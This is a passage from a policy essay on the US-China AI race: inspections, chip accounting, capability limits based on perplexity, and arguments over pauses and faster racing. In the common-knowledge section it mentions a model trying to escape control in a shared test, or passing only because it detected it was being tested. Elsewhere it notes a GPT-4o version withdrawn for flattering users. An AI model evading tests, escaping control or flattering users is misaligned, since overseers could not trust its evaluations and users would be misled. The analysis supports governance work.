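Resilience also has a mixed effect on the decision to race. Suppose it cuts the expected loss from catastrophe from 25 to 12 while the gain from racing stays at 16. A country that would have held back alongside its rival now prefers to race. If the same measures also protect the loser, so that second place is worth 50 instead of 20, the gain from racing falls to 10, which is less than the expected loss of 12, and restraint remains stable. Both kinds of defence are worth building because they save lives, but those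 that help a country live safely with a stronger rival do more for restraint than those that only limit the damage from accidents.

Mazarr's advice would not slow AI down. He aims to prevent a war over AI, and two countries could follow all of his advice while racing to AGI.

### How much trust could inspections create?

Inspections could make a government confident enough in its rival's restraint to hold back too. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is holding back, and it needs to be 64% confident before it does the same. Inspectors who would catch a racing country 80% of the time, and would never accuse a restrained one, visit and find nothing. The government's confidence rises to 83%, which is above the level it needs.

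If inspectors made only a quarter of the planned visits, chosen at random, one period with a clean record would raise confidence to only 56%. Three such periods would be enough, but only if each gave an independent chance of catching a cheat. Repeated inspections would not detect cheating at a secret site that the inspectors didn't know about.

The 80% comes from Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, a model of cooperation among governments and AI companies. It is an assumption about inspections, not a measurement. Young gives three conditions under which cooperation can last:

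- **Sharing research is valuable enough:** β > γ + ξ/μ
- **Verification is affordable:** θ ≤ μβ/δ
- **Punishment is severe enough:** ξ ≥ λα/δ

Here β is the amount that shared work adds to a common pool of knowledge, μ is that pool's value to each developer, and γ is how much sharing speeds up a developer's own work. λα is the private gain from racing, θ is the burden of verification, and δ is how much developers care about the future.

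The parameter ξ causes difficulty because it represents both the punishment of cheats and, in the payoffs, the harm that each developer suffers from its rivals' progress. It has to be small to meet the first condition and large to meet the third. If β is 1, γ is 0.2, μ is 2 and λα is 1, patient developers with δ at 0.9 can cooperate when ξ is between about 1.1 and 1.6. With δ at 0.6, no value of ξ allows cooperation. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every breach, whereas in the model a fifth of breaches can escape an audit. The conditions are therefore best read as a list of what an agreement needs.

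Young's practical proposals are more useful. Developers would register each large training run in advance, using a cryptographic record that they could not alter later. They could then prove, without revealing the model's design, that they had kept to the plan. After a confirmed breach, the developer would lose access to a shared pool of models within 72 hours. Automatic penalties would help because, under the grim trigger, both countries would rather forgive a breach than punish it. The pool is less plausible, since American companies would have to give their best models to the Chinese rivals they accuse of copying them.

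### Counting chips

Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. Brundage notes that only a few companies make the most advanced chips or the equipment to produce them, and that large data centres are hard to hide because of their construction and energy use. Each chip can do only so many calculations a second. Inspectors could therefore try to account for most of a country's computing power and limit the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute".

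For example, suppose a training run would take three months on all of a country's chips. If inspectors had accounted for 95% of the chips, the same run would take five years on the remaining 5%. But if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, it would take only six months, so inspectors would have to keep reducing the share of chips they couldn't account for as algorithms improved.

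Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal who is using them or for what. A company can train a model in another country's data centre, and Brundage cites a report that Chinese companies flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to do so. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, says that a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

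The article argues against Amodei's proposal for a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, which he modelled on the missile agreements of the 1970s. It objects that nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside, whereas satellites could count missiles.

Brundage hopes that special hardware will eventually report how chips are used without exposing a company's secrets. He was writing in 2025, and described this as research that still needed to speed up. For now, outsiders can check some things far better than others:

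| What a rival would want to know | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|
| How much computing power a country has | An approximate figure |
| Who controls a particular group of chips | Often unclear, because companies can use data centres abroad |
| Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Very little without access to the data centre |
| Whether a company follows its own safety rules | A good deal, if it lets evaluators in and they can publish what they find |

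The situation in the last row improved in 2026. Anthropic let the non-profit METR examine internal data and interview its staff, and METR concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This was awkward for a company whose chief executive had called for a slowdown, so the access evidently had some use. But Anthropic removed a lot from the published report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, and said that the removed details could have helped others go faster.

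Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This could help American companies trust one another. But Beijing would have to take the word of evaluators invited by American companies, and Washington would need comparable access in China.

### Is AI too hard to inspect?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control cannot work for AI. They place it in a "dead zone" of technologies whose military and civilian versions look alike and are both spread throughout the economy. To rule out a military use, inspectors would need to see a model's algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it. This information could show a rival what to copy and where to attack. Nuclear power stations were easier to inspect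 because a visit revealed little about a country's armed forces.

This is a strong objection to a ban on military AI. It is weaker against a limit on all very large training runs, because inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. They would still need to know how much computation each run used, but that is less than Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors would have to see. Whether inspectors could measure the computation without learning more about the run depends on the hardware that Brundage describes.

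Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. They point out that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while the rockets still launched from above ground. This difference helped inspectors, though nobody had designed it for that purpose.

An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could create such differences deliberately. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on dedicated chips, and require them to record their decisions in a form people can follow. They would sell advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets.

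A watermark identifies a system as military, but a cheat could leave it out, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. Regular audits would make cheating riskier. The cartel could still support the pledge that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen to keep people in command of military AI, because each side would have records to audit. It would do little to slow the race to AGI, since its rules cover how armed forces use AI, not how capable AI becomes.

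### Making the danger common knowledge

A danger is common knowledge when both governments know about it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. This matters because a worried leader has no reason to hold back if she thinks her rival is unconcerned.

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help, as could shared testing. Brundage suggests joint safety research, visits to each other's laboratories and advance notice of major new models. He expects the two governments to find common ground on keeping AI under human oversight, protecting the most capable models from theft and preventing terrorists from getting AI help with weapons of mass destruction. If both governments ran the same test and watched the same model try to escape control, the less worried one would find the danger harder to dismiss. If the model passed, the danger could become easier to dismiss, even if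 the model passed only because it detected that it was being tested.

OpenAI's leaders went further on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its competitors were following comparable standards.

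A limit of this kind has an advantage over a general promise to go slowly because nobody wins the prize beyond it while it holds, so a country that keeps the agreement doesn't have to fear defeat. The limit also has no fixed end date, so it avoids the unravelling that a known deadline causes.

The weak point of a capability limit is how to measure capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct token a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that perplexity captures only the first stage of training, and that scores depend on how each company divides up text and which data it uses. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored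 about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them.

Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed perplexity as a measure, has admitted that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them with internal code. Amodei still welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability.

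Diario TI notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal also gives governments no particular role.

Amodei (2026) would rely on the law instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published hours before OpenAI's essay, sets out principles for AI legislation. According to Diario TI, he wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model's training or release. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

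A law could hold American companies to the same rules, which a voluntary agreement may not, but it could not bind China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China refused and raced anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

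A pause would be a much more convincing signal than a speech, because a government that meant to race would be reluctant to give up months of its lead. The United States would also lose part of its lead if China used the time to catch up. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

China has so far treated American proposals with suspicion. Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which saw the plan in Amodei's September essay as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". China would probably be just as suspicious of limits written by American companies using a measure one of them had chosen. The two countries would take longer to agree on a test they designed together, but each would have more reason to believe the result.

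### Would a faster race be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster and more open race. She starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself frightens its rival into arming too. Uncertainty makes this worse, and she blames it for the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. She wants to shorten the approach to AGI because it could be another such period.

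She also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage. A government could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. If both sides' systems used common methods, their leaders would expect more similar results from a given move.

Her case assumes that governments can see one another's test results and use of computing power. She admits that an open country might lose ground to a secretive one, which is another prisoner's dilemma. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, an estimate that already looks long after the advances of 2026. And AGI could calm a crisis only if both governments could trust its forecasts, which would require solving much of the alignment problem first.

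Brundage expects AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. As evidence that such speed is dangerous, he cites how competition has already affected AI companies. They once held some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model. The three leading companies each had a safety policy that let them relax their safeguards if others did. Companies might be hurrying partly because testing methods have improved, but better testing should also catch more faults before release, and OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

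He also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides respond to each other faster than people can step in. A hotline would be too slow to stop one unless the two governments had prepared for it.

Most of the benefits Kreps describes come from openness, and a slower race could be just as open. A faster race would make openness harder to achieve because it would leave less time to build the tools for checking an agreement on AI. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. A faster race would also weaken the threat of retaliation. In the earlier example with a racing gain of 16 and a danger of 10, that threat keeps both countries restrained if AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before anyone detects a breach. If faster progress raised the chance to 70%, a country would do better by cheating.
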